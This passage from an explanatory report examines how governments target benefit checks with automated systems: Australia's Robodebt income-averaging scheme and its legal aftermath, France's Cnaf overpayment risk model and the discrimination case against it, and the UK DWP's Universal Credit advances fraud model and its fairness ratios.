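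People were at risk if they had irregular income and either did not respond or did not send the right documents. About 60% of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilot did not respond, far more than the budget process had assumed. As in the IRS's mail audits, officials treated a lack of response as settling the matter, although people who had moved, were unwell or couldn't manage an online system were less likely to respond.

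### Where an objective could lie

Robodebt had no training loss or labels, but people still decided what to measure, which cases to include and what would happen when nobody replied. An objective could be found in those decisions, or in the budget figure they were meant to deliver.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the scheme's stated purpose as identifying and recovering overpayments that probably resulted from underreported earnings. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government also presented the scheme more broadly, as a way to "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud and non-compliance". This broader purpose fits the scheme's rules poorly, because they did not distinguish lies from mistakes. The evidence before the Royal Commission was also that welfare fraud was minuscule.

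In May 2015 the government announced a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Cabinet paper projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. Human Services' compliance staff had been under pressure to do more reviews since at least 2014, and the Royal Commission describes a "powerful drive for savings" around the proposal.

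The choice of cases followed from that number. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. At that rate, 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 years. The new scheme also covered files with smaller discrepancies and weaker signs of overpayment, starting with the three tax years from 2010 to 2013. The Royal Commission points out that officers had probably already recovered most of the money from those years, because they had started with the most promising files. The savings estimate seems to have been calculated as if the remaining files held large debts too.

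So many reviews were possible only because officers no longer did the checking. An officer used to read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do that work. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The anticipated savings depended on recipients responding online without an officer's help.

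Officials' responses to bad news are more revealing than the scheme's design. They went ahead despite the 95% result from 2014. Someone drafted a brief for the head of Human Services about the pilot, in which many people had not replied, but a manager stopped the brief. Staff launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version. In 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began setting debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The law magazine LSJ mentions a March 2017 decision that explicitly found the method unlawful. Human Services corrected the individual cases, did not appeal and continued averaging everyone else's income.

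It handled legal advice in much the same way. In late 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A brief to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the scheme would need new legislation. The Cabinet paper a few weeks later described legislation as unnecessary, left out averaging and promised that the way officials assessed income would not change. In 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and Social Services never had the draft finalized. The government conceded only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in September 2019.

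### How officials and ministers explain it

The departments' main defence was that nothing had changed. They said Human Services had matched tax data for years, had sometimes averaged incomes, and now did so only as a "last resort" when a recipient had not provided better information. A Social Services lawyer supported this position in 2017 but cited no legislation or case. Human Services also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt.

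That percentage cannot show that the debts were right, because it counts an averaged debt as a success. The claim about past practice has more support. The Royal Commission accepts that officers had occasionally averaged incomes, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The anti-corruption commission also found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, but only after they had examined a case thoroughly and still lacked information. Robodebt averaged incomes without that thorough examination.

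Two of the middle managers who developed the scheme, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, testified that they had believed averaging was lawful. They relied on, but misunderstood, a provision that allowed it in specific circumstances. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, accepted that the Cabinet paper was likely to mislead ministers and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission rejected this and concluded that she had known the paper was misleading and stayed silent.

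Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet as minister for social services. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, maintains that officials conceived the scheme, that he relied on their advice, and that he left the portfolio before they put it into operation. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he signed a brief about the need for legislation and did not ask why the need had disappeared. The anti-corruption commission, which heard further evidence, did not accept that he should have noticed the problem. It blamed the two departments, especially Social Services, for failing to tell ministers.

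Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services in 2016 and 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue the scheme. He improved the online process, and the Royal Commission found that he wanted both to make it easier to use and to limit public embarrassment. It also found that he would not reconsider averaging or the burden of proof.

### Savings or overpayments

One could describe Robodebt as a scheme for saving money or as a defective attempt to find real overpayments. The second description has some support, since a gap between an employer's records and a recipient's declarations is a reasonable place to start looking, and some recipients had been overpaid. The software also included rules meant to allow for differences in people's circumstances. Ryman and Britton may well have thought they were uncovering genuine debts, and the Royal Commission could not conclude that either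 meant to mislead Cabinet.

This account cannot explain why officials ignored so much evidence that the debts were wrong. It also fits badly with how they treated people who went to court. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling, but it recalculated her debt from other evidence, arrived at zero and hoped the case would end. The department could therefore work out an accurate figure when it had to, yet it kept using averaging for people who did not sue.

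The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, had always known and intended that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme. It also concluded that he told Social Services officials the opposite. If averaging had been an incidental flaw in a search for overpayments, he could have dropped it when Social Services objected. But according to the Royal Commission, the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging.

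The financial results may seem to count against the savings explanation. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out these estimates at a July 2023 press conference, transcribed in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP News' *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'* puts the planned savings at A$4.7 billion, which presumably includes the later extensions to more tax years.

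But people can pursue savings and fail to make any. The promised savings improved the budget forecasts as soon as Cabinet approved them, and in December 2016 they helped the government plan for a balanced budget. Later, Human Services had to hire many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, and the debts turned out to be fewer and, on average, smaller than forecast. Nobody knows how many debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them, which suggests that officials watched other things more closely than net savings.

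Robodebt sent people letters based on the gap between two sets of records, and charged them debts based on an averaged gap that they had failed to disprove. It did not rank people by what they were likely to repay, so savings were not, strictly speaking, its effective objective either. The promised savings explain why officials chose those rules and kept them. The evidence of financial pressure is much firmer than in the Dutch childcare case because it includes the budget figures and the departments' own correspondence. The best-supported description is that officials built Robodebt to deliver promised savings by claiming overpayments, and used a method that could not tell real overpayments from false ones.

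### How many people, and how much money

Accounts of Robodebt give very different totals, mostly because they count different things. The 866,857 cases in the Cabinet paper were planned reviews, not people or debts, and they covered only the first three tax years.

Albanese spoke of A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, gives A$1.73 billion and about 433,000 people. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, said the 433,000 were the people identified in the Federal Court and that there were tens of thousands of others. That would explain why Albanese's count is higher, but not the full difference of 93,000 people.

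A third group, about 381,000 people, had paid something and were due a refund. The Royal Commission puts the total refunded at A$746 million, slightly less than the A$752 million in the Senate report. Either total averages almost A$2,000 per person.

The Royal Commission also reports that the government wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. This figure is close to the total debt raised, so it almost certainly includes debts that people had already paid. Adding the A$746 million to it would count the same money twice.

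### Settlements, corruption findings and new law

The government settled a first class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. It had already promised to refund or cancel the averaged debts, and the settlement added a fund of A$112 million, including legal costs. BTW Media notes that the court approved the settlement without deciding every allegation or anyone's individual losses. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half the recipients got settlement payments of less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

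The second settlement, announced in 2025, is worth A$548.5 million. *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement, Largest in Australian* puts total compensation and repayments at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure can be reached by adding both settlements to the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, which means much of it is money that people never owed and never paid.

The same newsletter predicted that more than 450,000 people would benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people would share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800. The larger number may include everyone the case covers, not only those who will receive money. Payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits, where they could otherwise count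 as income.

In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission published its findings on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. Withnell had misled Social Services officials in 2015. The commission was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead Cabinet's expenditure committee, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no legislation. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In 2017 she left the 2014 legal advice out of one response and, in another, wrongly suggested that the scheme had changed since that advice. The Ombudsman's report that April endorsed the scheme's rules, and ministers cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was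 lawful.

The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. Both had made important admissions to its investigators, but Australian law does not allow prosecutors to use those admissions against them, and the other evidence was not enough to prove an offence. The government then released the Royal Commission's sealed chapter on the referrals, which Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) covered in April.

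In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek wrote on the government's behalf that it had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. According to the anti-corruption commission, the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are in place. Departments are now supposed to document the assumptions behind any savings they expect from checking benefits. Doing this would have exposed the weakest part of the Robodebt proposal.

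The Royal Commission had also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

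## French family benefits: a published target and its critics

The Robodebt commission asked Australia to consider publishing the algorithms behind automated decisions. France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has published the model that helps its inspectors choose whom to check. In January 2026 it released the code and a technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), which lists every input and its weight. Outsiders no longer have to infer the model's target from the pattern of checks, as researchers did with the IRS. Twenty-five organisations are still asking France's highest administrative court to ban the model, because the checks fall heavily on poor households, single mothers and foreigners.

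Cnaf's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. These include housing aid, a minimum income known as RSA, and a top-up for low-paid workers, called the in-work benefit here. In 2024 the offices carried out 31.5 million checks, 92% of them automatic corrections based on other agencies' data. The model prompted 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total, but it prompted 46% of the on-site checks. These are the most intrusive kind, in which a sworn inspector meets the household, often at home.

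### Six hundred euros over six months

The model predicts whether a household's file contains an overpayment that totals at least €600 and has lasted at least six months. Its labels come from a random audit sample of 12,000 files, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. Random sampling avoids the selective labels that weakened the Dutch childcare model. Cnaf will keep the model fixed for several years, so the results of the checks it prompts can't feed back into its scores.

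The sample covers October 2021 to March 2023, but since March 2025, people claiming RSA or the in-work benefit have received income forms that Cnaf fills in with data from employers and other agencies. Cnaf therefore built two models, one with 17 inputs for the months before prefilled forms and one with 11 inputs for the months after. A household's score covers the past 24 months and weights each model by how many of those months it covers. In December 2026, for most of the country, the first model covers about three months and the second about 21, and the first drops out of the score in March 2027.

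### One household's score

Both models are **logistic regressions**. This method adds up the contributions of the inputs and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that a file meets the target, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if a description fits the household and 0 if it doesn't, each b is the weight of that description, and a is a starting value. Raising e to the power of b gives an odds ratio, the number by which that description multiplies the odds p / (1 − p). A calculation by hand only requires multiplying the starting odds by the odds ratios that apply.

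This example uses an invented single mother who earns about 80% of the full-time minimum wage. She receives €450 a month in benefits, including €180 from the in-work benefit, and she moved off RSA once in the past two years, when she found her job. The note lists odds ratios but not the starting value, so the 8% score used here for a household with none of the listed risk factors is an assumption. The table uses the second model's odds ratios.

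| Circumstance | Odds ratio | Odds so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting household (invented) | – | 0.087 | 8% |
| Benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month | 1.8 | 0.157 | 14% |
| In-work benefit between €150 and €250 | 2.0 | 0.313 | 24% |
| One move on or off RSA in 24 months | 1.5 | 0.470 | 32% |
| Her son, still at home, turns 20 | 2.1 | 0.986 | 50% |
| She lowers the income on her prefilled forms | 2.9 | 2.860 | 74% |

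Her earnings and status as a single parent don't appear in the table because both have an odds ratio of 1. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and get less than €200 a month in benefits would start from the same 8% and end up below 3%.

The last row applies to people who lower the prefilled figure by more than €150 a month on average, on at least two quarterly forms, when no specialist unit has verified the change. This multiplies the odds by 2.9, although Cnaf describes the factor as applying to the risk score. The mother's score rises from 50% to 74%, about one and a half times. The weight deserves some caution because the sample predates prefilled forms, so nobody in it had corrected one. A person who changes a figure supplied by an employer may also have a good reason.

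An odds ratio describes the effect of one input when the others stay the same, so it is a poor guide to who ends up with a high score. In the first model, receiving more than €525 a month in family allowances has an odds ratio of 0.8, which lowers a family's score. Yet 29% of such families in the sample met the target, compared with 19% of households without family allowances. The families receiving more than €525 tend to have other characteristics that raise the score.

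### What the target leaves out

Cnaf's stated purpose is to pay every household the right amount, but underpayments don't count towards the target. They make up about a quarter of the sums Cnaf corrects across all its checks, and a smaller share in the checks officials carry out themselves. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that in 2025 underpayments were 45% of the sums corrected automatically, 20% of those corrected after a request for documents, and 12% of those corrected after an on-site check. Choosing files for their likely overpayments may contribute to this pattern, though the model prompts fewer than half of the on-site checks.

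Cnaf targets only overpayments because they are more common than underpayments and last longer. It estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. It set the six-month minimum because shorter errors often resolve without an inspector. Separately, Cnaf uses its data to find people who haven't claimed benefits they are entitled to.

These are good reasons to give overpayments more weight, but they don't explain why underpayments get none. A target could include large, lasting errors in either direction. If lasting underpayments are as rare as Cnaf believes, including them would take little away from the search for overpayments. Including them might make the predictions less accurate, because the two kinds of error may have different causes, but Cnaf doesn't make this argument in its note.

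The target also does not distinguish intentional errors from unintentional ones. Officials classify 7% of the checks prompted by the model as fraud, so the other 93% end in an honest error or no error. The model still accounts for 26% of the fraud cases Cnaf detects, compared with 30% for a specialist unit that looks for organised or high-value fraud.

Even so, inspectors may treat a place on the list as a sign of fraud. Vincent Dubois, a sociologist whom Cnaf commissioned to study its checks, reported in 2016 that inspectors tended to presume fraud in the selected files and investigate accordingly. One official told him that inspectors thought there must be something to find if they had been sent to a household. His study concerned an earlier version of the model, but high-risk files still appear at the top of the inspectors' work list.

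The fixed threshold also makes households with larger benefits more likely to meet the target. If Cnaf overpays someone by 20% for six months, the error comes to €240 on a benefit of €200 a month and €840 on one of €700. Only the second meets the target. Cnaf acknowledges this effect when it explains why larger benefits raise the score. Because most of its benefits are means-tested, a threshold in euros tilts the search towards poorer households even before anyone chooses the model's inputs.

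Cnaf kept the €600 threshold from its previous model, built in 2018, although inflation has made it easier to reach. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records a discussion of using a different target, such as €1,000. Cnaf had compared some basic statistics for other thresholds and found none that seemed better, but it considered building a full model for each one disproportionate work. So it can't tell how much the choice of target affects who gets checked, a comparison that revealed a lot about American tax audits.

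### The inputs Cnaf kept and dropped

French law prohibits discrimination on 26 grounds, and Cnaf holds data related to seven of them: sex, age, nationality, disability, family situation, place of residence and economic vulnerability. Its rule was to keep a sensitive input only if benefit law provided a reason for the input's link to the target. The rule excluded sex, because no benefit depends on it, and also excluded the household's address. It allowed the ages of children, because several benefits end when a child reaches a certain age.

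Cnaf excluded nationality as too sensitive, although it would have met the criteria for inclusion. Foreigners must meet specific conditions to receive some benefits, and Cnaf accepts that this can lead to overpayments. Disability benefits met the criteria but were later dropped because they didn't improve the predictions enough. Cnaf also excluded past checks and disputes, along with data on how people contact their local office. Earlier versions of the model had used the number of days on which someone logged into the website.

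The rule excludes inputs that merely correlate with errors, which the Dutch agencies failed to do. But it could never exclude poverty, because benefit law is largely about how little people have. In the second model, the score rises with total benefits, with the in-work benefit and with moves on or off RSA, and it falls sharply for households with incomes above twice the minimum wage. The first model also counts RSA itself and a supplement for larger families on modest incomes.

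This matters more in France than in the other countries described so far. The 2008 anti-discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment based on "particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation", so low income is a protected trait. Cnaf states in its note that the only inputs that carry a risk of direct discrimination are those that reflect a household's economic situation. Cnaf calls these inputs unavoidable because the benefits with the most errors depend on income.

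Cnaf adds that the poorest households are not its main focus. In the random sample, 15% of households with no income met the target, compared with 26% of those with some income below 40% of the minimum wage, because people with no income to declare make fewer mistakes in their declarations. Checking households at random, or checking those that receive the most, would put more pressure on households with no income. This argument is fair for those households, but it hardly applies to the ones just above them, whose earnings change from month to month.

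### How a score becomes a check

Every month Cnaf calculates a score for each household, and inspectors receive a list of files in descending order of risk, without the scores. They may use other information, and they plan their visits partly to save travel. Cnaf sets a minimum interval between two checks prompted by the model. It used to be 12 or 18 months, depending on whether the first check had a financial effect, and since March 2026 it has been 24 months.

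How closely inspectors follow the list matters legally as well as practically. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision. Cnaf replied that 37% of the files its 2018 model scored at 0.9 or more had not led to a check within twelve months. It argued that an inspector must therefore be making the decision.

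In *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, the challengers' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, draws the opposite conclusion from the same table. The share of households checked within a year rises from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 54%, 60% and 63% in the three bands above. He objects that the table mixes different kinds of checks and pools local offices with different cutoffs, either of which could hide some of the score's influence. The minutes of Cnaf's ethics group support him. They record that inspectors check the top 1% of scores "almost exhaustively", which is hard to reconcile with the 37% figure in the same minutes.

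Some files may have gone unchecked under a fixed rule that excludes people an inspector has visited too recently, rather than because an inspector decided to skip them. Nobody has published a breakdown of the reasons. Cnaf has promised to track the share of files left unchecked at each level of risk, and for which groups.

### The internal study

In October 2025 Cnaf's statistics department gave the ethics committee a study of who gets high scores. The committee includes some of the challengers, and the study soon became evidence in court. It covers the 2018 model, then still in use, and the new one, which Cnaf's documents call the 2025 or 2026 model. These are the main figures for the 2018 model, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports them:

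| Group | All recipients | Top 5% of scores | Checks prompted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the disabled child allowance | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, foreign | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both foreign | 4% | 8% | 10% |

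The brief also gives separate figures for people from outside the European Union, but it seems to mislabel them. It puts couples in which both partners are non-EU nationals at 6.8% of all recipients, which can't be right if all couples with two foreign partners make up only 4%. The 6.8% is probably a share of couples.

There is enough information to compare checks with errors for single parents. In the random sample, 31% of their files had an overpayment that met the target, compared with 18% of all files, which implies about 15% of everyone else's. Single parents were thus twice as likely as others to have the kind of error Cnaf was looking for, but their share of the checks implies that they were about five times as likely to be checked because of the model.

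The target alone can't explain the difference. Single parents make up 27% of the files that meet it, so they would make up 27% of checks if those files were picked at random. They made up 49% of the checks the model prompted. The rest of the gap comes from ranking people by probability and checking only the very top. Households with several risk factors are concentrated there, and many of them are single-parent families on low and changing incomes. The other families with overpayments are spread more thinly down the list, where inspectors rarely look.

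Checking more households would therefore make the selection less lopsided. According to estimates in the ethics group's minutes, single parents would make up about 50% of the checks if Cnaf checked the households with the top 1% of scores, and 40 to 43% if it checked the top 5%. But checking the top 5% would mean 690,000 checks instead of 138,000, so the number of single parents checked would roughly quadruple, from about 69,000 to more than 276,000. Cnaf expects to run more of these checks, because prefilled forms make many older checks unnecessary and free up staff.

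Under the new model, single parents make up 43% of the top 5% of scores for the period before prefilled forms, the same as under the 2018 model, and 40% for the period after. Neither version has an input for single parenthood. The input that describes the adults' work puts 98% of single parents in a broad reference category, along with other single people and some couples, where it has no effect on the score. Cnaf's more careful choice of inputs has changed the result for single parents very little so far.

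There is less public information about how the new model affects the other groups. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's second brief, *Mémoire en observations* (January 2026), lists the groups that the study still found over-represented, including RSA recipients, the unemployed, families with a disabled child and non-EU nationals, but gives no percentages. Nationality shows the same pattern as in the Dutch case, where removing the field did not remove the correlation. The ethics group asked Cnaf to extend its detailed analysis of single parents to nationality and disability.

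### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, brought case 498440 before the Conseil d'État in October 2024. They had asked Cnaf to withdraw its decision to score households, and Cnaf had not answered, which French law treats as a refusal. The court has to review that refusal, according to the English translation of the application from Amnesty International (2024), whose French section is among the fifteen. Ten more organisations have since joined, including the trade union CGT and the European Network Against Racism.

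Cnaf had declined to release the 2018 model at issue in the case, and the commission that rules on access to public documents had agreed, because disclosure might help people commit fraud. The challengers therefore had to argue from the 2010 and 2014 versions. Cnaf then published its new model on 15 January 2026, five days before it filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the code. The challengers, who still hadn't seen the 2018 coefficients, responded by asking the court, as a fallback, to end the scoring from January 2026 because of the new model.

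One dispute is over the model's purpose. The challengers say that the model detects overpayments rather than fraud, and that recovering overpayments is a weaker reason for processing the personal data of millions of people. Cnaf argued in court that the purpose was to fight fraud, but its own technical note, published during the case, states that all checks except those by its specialist fraud unit are meant to find errors, not fraud. Cnaf's press kit of April 2026 includes the model in a report on fighting fraud, but describes it as a tool for correct payment that also identifies underpayments. The challengers' description is more accurate, because the target contains no indication of intent and inspectors find underpayments only by chance, in files selected for other reasons.

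Their claim of direct discrimination is broader. They argue that any published input tied to a protected trait is unlawful if its odds ratio is above 1. Cnaf replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The challengers answer, reasonably, that using a person's income to work out what they are owed doesn't disadvantage them, but using it to send an inspector does.

One of the challengers' weaker examples is an odds ratio of 1.9 for child support payments, which they cite as discrimination against separated families. But the same ratio applies to people who report receiving no such payments, who account for half of all files. The input probably identifies households that have to file quarterly income forms, whether or not the parents are separated. The challengers' argument would also rule out nearly any risk model for means-tested benefits, however accurate. They accept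 this, and propose random checks or checks based on patterns of serious fraud that people identify by hand.

Indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, is the stronger claim. France's equality ombudsperson, the Défenseure des droits, told the court in October 2025 that the evidence was enough to presume it, which would leave Cnaf to justify the disparities. She called sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives, but found that Cnaf had not supplied enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue them. La Quadrature du Net (2026) overstates her opinion by presenting it as confirmation of "serious discrimination", and the December brief does so by stating that she saw no legitimate aim.

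In January 2026, Cnaf replied that its own study was not reliable or meaningful evidence. The challengers point out that the study covers every recipient in 2024, so there is no sampling error. They also argue that the top 5% of scores must include nearly everyone inspectors check because of the model. Their case does not depend much on that argument, because the study also reports the actual checks, and for most of the groups it covers, the disparities are slightly larger in those checks than in the top 5% of scores.

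In the same brief, Cnaf wrote that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh treats this as an admission that the aim is to target the poor. It reads more naturally as a description of what follows from the target, and Cnaf adds in the same sentence that households with no income face fewer checks. But a claim of indirect discrimination depends on whether Cnaf can justify the effect, not on its aim.

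Cnaf's justification is that it has few inspectors and must send them where errors are most likely. The challengers reply that these errors are common because the state made the benefits complicated, and that the state can't then use that complexity to justify checking poor people more. This argument has some force, and Cnaf's use of prefilled forms suggests that it partly agrees. After a year, people were approving 96% of these forms without asking for a change. Still, simpler forms don't help an agency decide which of the remaining errors to look for.

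A random check finds a qualifying overpayment 18% of the time. Cnaf's technical note gives no equivalent figure for checks prompted by either model, so it does not show how much either improves on random selection. Cnaf plans to compare the new model with random selection and with a simple ranking by the amount of benefit received. If the new model is only slightly better than random selection, the claim that the disparities are necessary would be very hard to defend. If it is much better, the court would face a real conflict between finding errors and treating groups equally.

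The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so that its ruling would apply across Europe. No decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

In November La Quadrature du Net opened a separate case about checks on benefit recipients requested by the police. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that officers request several thousand of these checks each year and need only say that they suspect someone. The request sends these households to an inspector, whatever their score.

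## UK Universal Credit: official descriptions set against measured results

Cnaf has published its model's inputs and weights, but not how much better the model does than random checks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) keeps its model's inputs secret, but it has compared the model with a control sample and published how often the model flags certain groups and how often those flags prove right. The results don't always fit the department's description of its use of AI.

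The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait for their first payment, and an advance lends them up to that amount. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the 2024–25 financial year, worth £0.8 billion, or a little under £600 each. Online applications had proved vulnerable to fraud. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, cites an official estimate of 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the first 18 months.

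### From a request to a refusal

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, learned from DWP's accounts that the department trialled the model in 2021–22. DWP has used it in live service since May 2022. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a yes-or-no classifier that outputs the "probability of UC Advance being fraudulent". The target variable comes from the outcomes of past advance requests. UKAuthority reports that the training data consisted of historical claimant data and fraud referrals.

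DWP sends requests that score above a threshold to a caseworker and holds back the advance until the caseworker responds, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The claimant has to find and send more evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. DWP mixes in some requests the model rated low risk, so that caseworkers don't assume every referral is suspect. The outcomes go back into the training data, where the low-risk cases should ease the problem of selective labels.

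In January 2024 a DWP official told MPs that the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and politicians. Big Issue reported this as the end of automatic suspensions for people flagged by AI. Advances are still held for a caseworker to review, so the change probably applied to other payments.

When DWP measures the model's accuracy, it counts a flag as correct if the caseworker refused the advance, and describes the refused requests as confirmed fraud. But a caseworker might also refuse an honest claimant who couldn't produce the right documents. If the training labels use the same definition, the model predicts refusals, which are only a proxy for fraud.

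### Who gets flagged, and how often the flag is right

DWP summarised its first fairness results in its 2023–24 accounts, long before it published any. It reported no "immediate concerns of discrimination" and withheld the details because they might help fraudsters, as the Public Law Project noted. The charity later used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A disparity isn't automatically discrimination, so both accounts can be true, but DWP's summary gave readers no indication of the disparities.

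DWP published a full assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025. For each group, it gives two ratios relative to a comparison group, one for how often the model flagged requests and one for how often the flags proved right.

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Flag proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
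| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling than the 49.24 for people over 65, who made only 0.1% of the requests and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were right just over half as often.

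Age is the only protected trait in the table. DWP has an optional equality questionnaire, but too few of the flagged claimants answered it for an analysis by race, sex or disability. The illness question is not a substitute, because it covers conditions that don't legally count as disabilities. The model was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness than other people, but this doesn't rule out a disadvantage for disabled people.

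DWP calls a result "good" when its two ratios are consistent, which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below it. By this standard, the results for couples and for people with an illness are good, while those for non-UK nationals and everyone over 44 need attention.

This is a poor test. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from single people, and caseworkers refuse 30 of those 100. Both numbers are invented, because DWP has published only the ratios. For every 10,000 requests from couples, the ratios then imply 83 flags and about 6 refusals. The model would subject more couples than single people to unfounded checks (77 against 70), although it flags couples less often. With a lower refusal rate, couples might face fewer unfounded checks than single people, but a flag on a couple would still be right only a quarter as often. DWP nevertheless counts this as a sign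 that the model is working effectively.

For non-UK nationals, the same starting figures give 227 flags and 66 refusals, both more than twice the numbers for UK nationals. The National Audit Office describes both older claimants and non-UK nationals as "over-referred". The evidence for this is good for older claimants, whose flags are right less often, but incomplete for non-UK nationals. Settling the question would require knowing how much fraud the model misses in each group, which DWP's checks on low-risk requests could help show if there are enough of them. Even so, 161 legitimate requests from non-UK nationals would face a check in this example, compared with 70 from UK nationals.

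Nationality is apparently not an input to the model. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified details of the model and accepted that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor. It closed its inquiry in August 2026, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). If nationality is not an input, the ratio of 2.27 must come from inputs that correlate with it, as in the later Dutch childcare model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. Leaving nationality out of the inputs doesn't by itself establish this, though the IMA may have seen other evidence. DWP's ratio covers all foreign nationals together, so it doesn't show the figure for EU citizens separately.

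### Why DWP kept the model

DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, but promised to retrain it. Its main reasons were that a person always makes the decision, the results were good for some groups, payments are hardly delayed, and the model finds fraud better than random checks. DWP also argued that asking every claimant for proof would burden far more people.

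The argument about burden is strong, because before DWP had the model and other data-driven checks, it made everyone who wanted an advance attend a face-to-face appointment. The argument about human decisions is weaker, because a caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal, but by then the claimant has had to find the extra evidence.

Flagged advance requests that a caseworker approved took a median of one day longer than requests that passed without a check. That is reassuring about the typical case, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they can't wait for their first payment.

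### Three times better than random, and under £5 million

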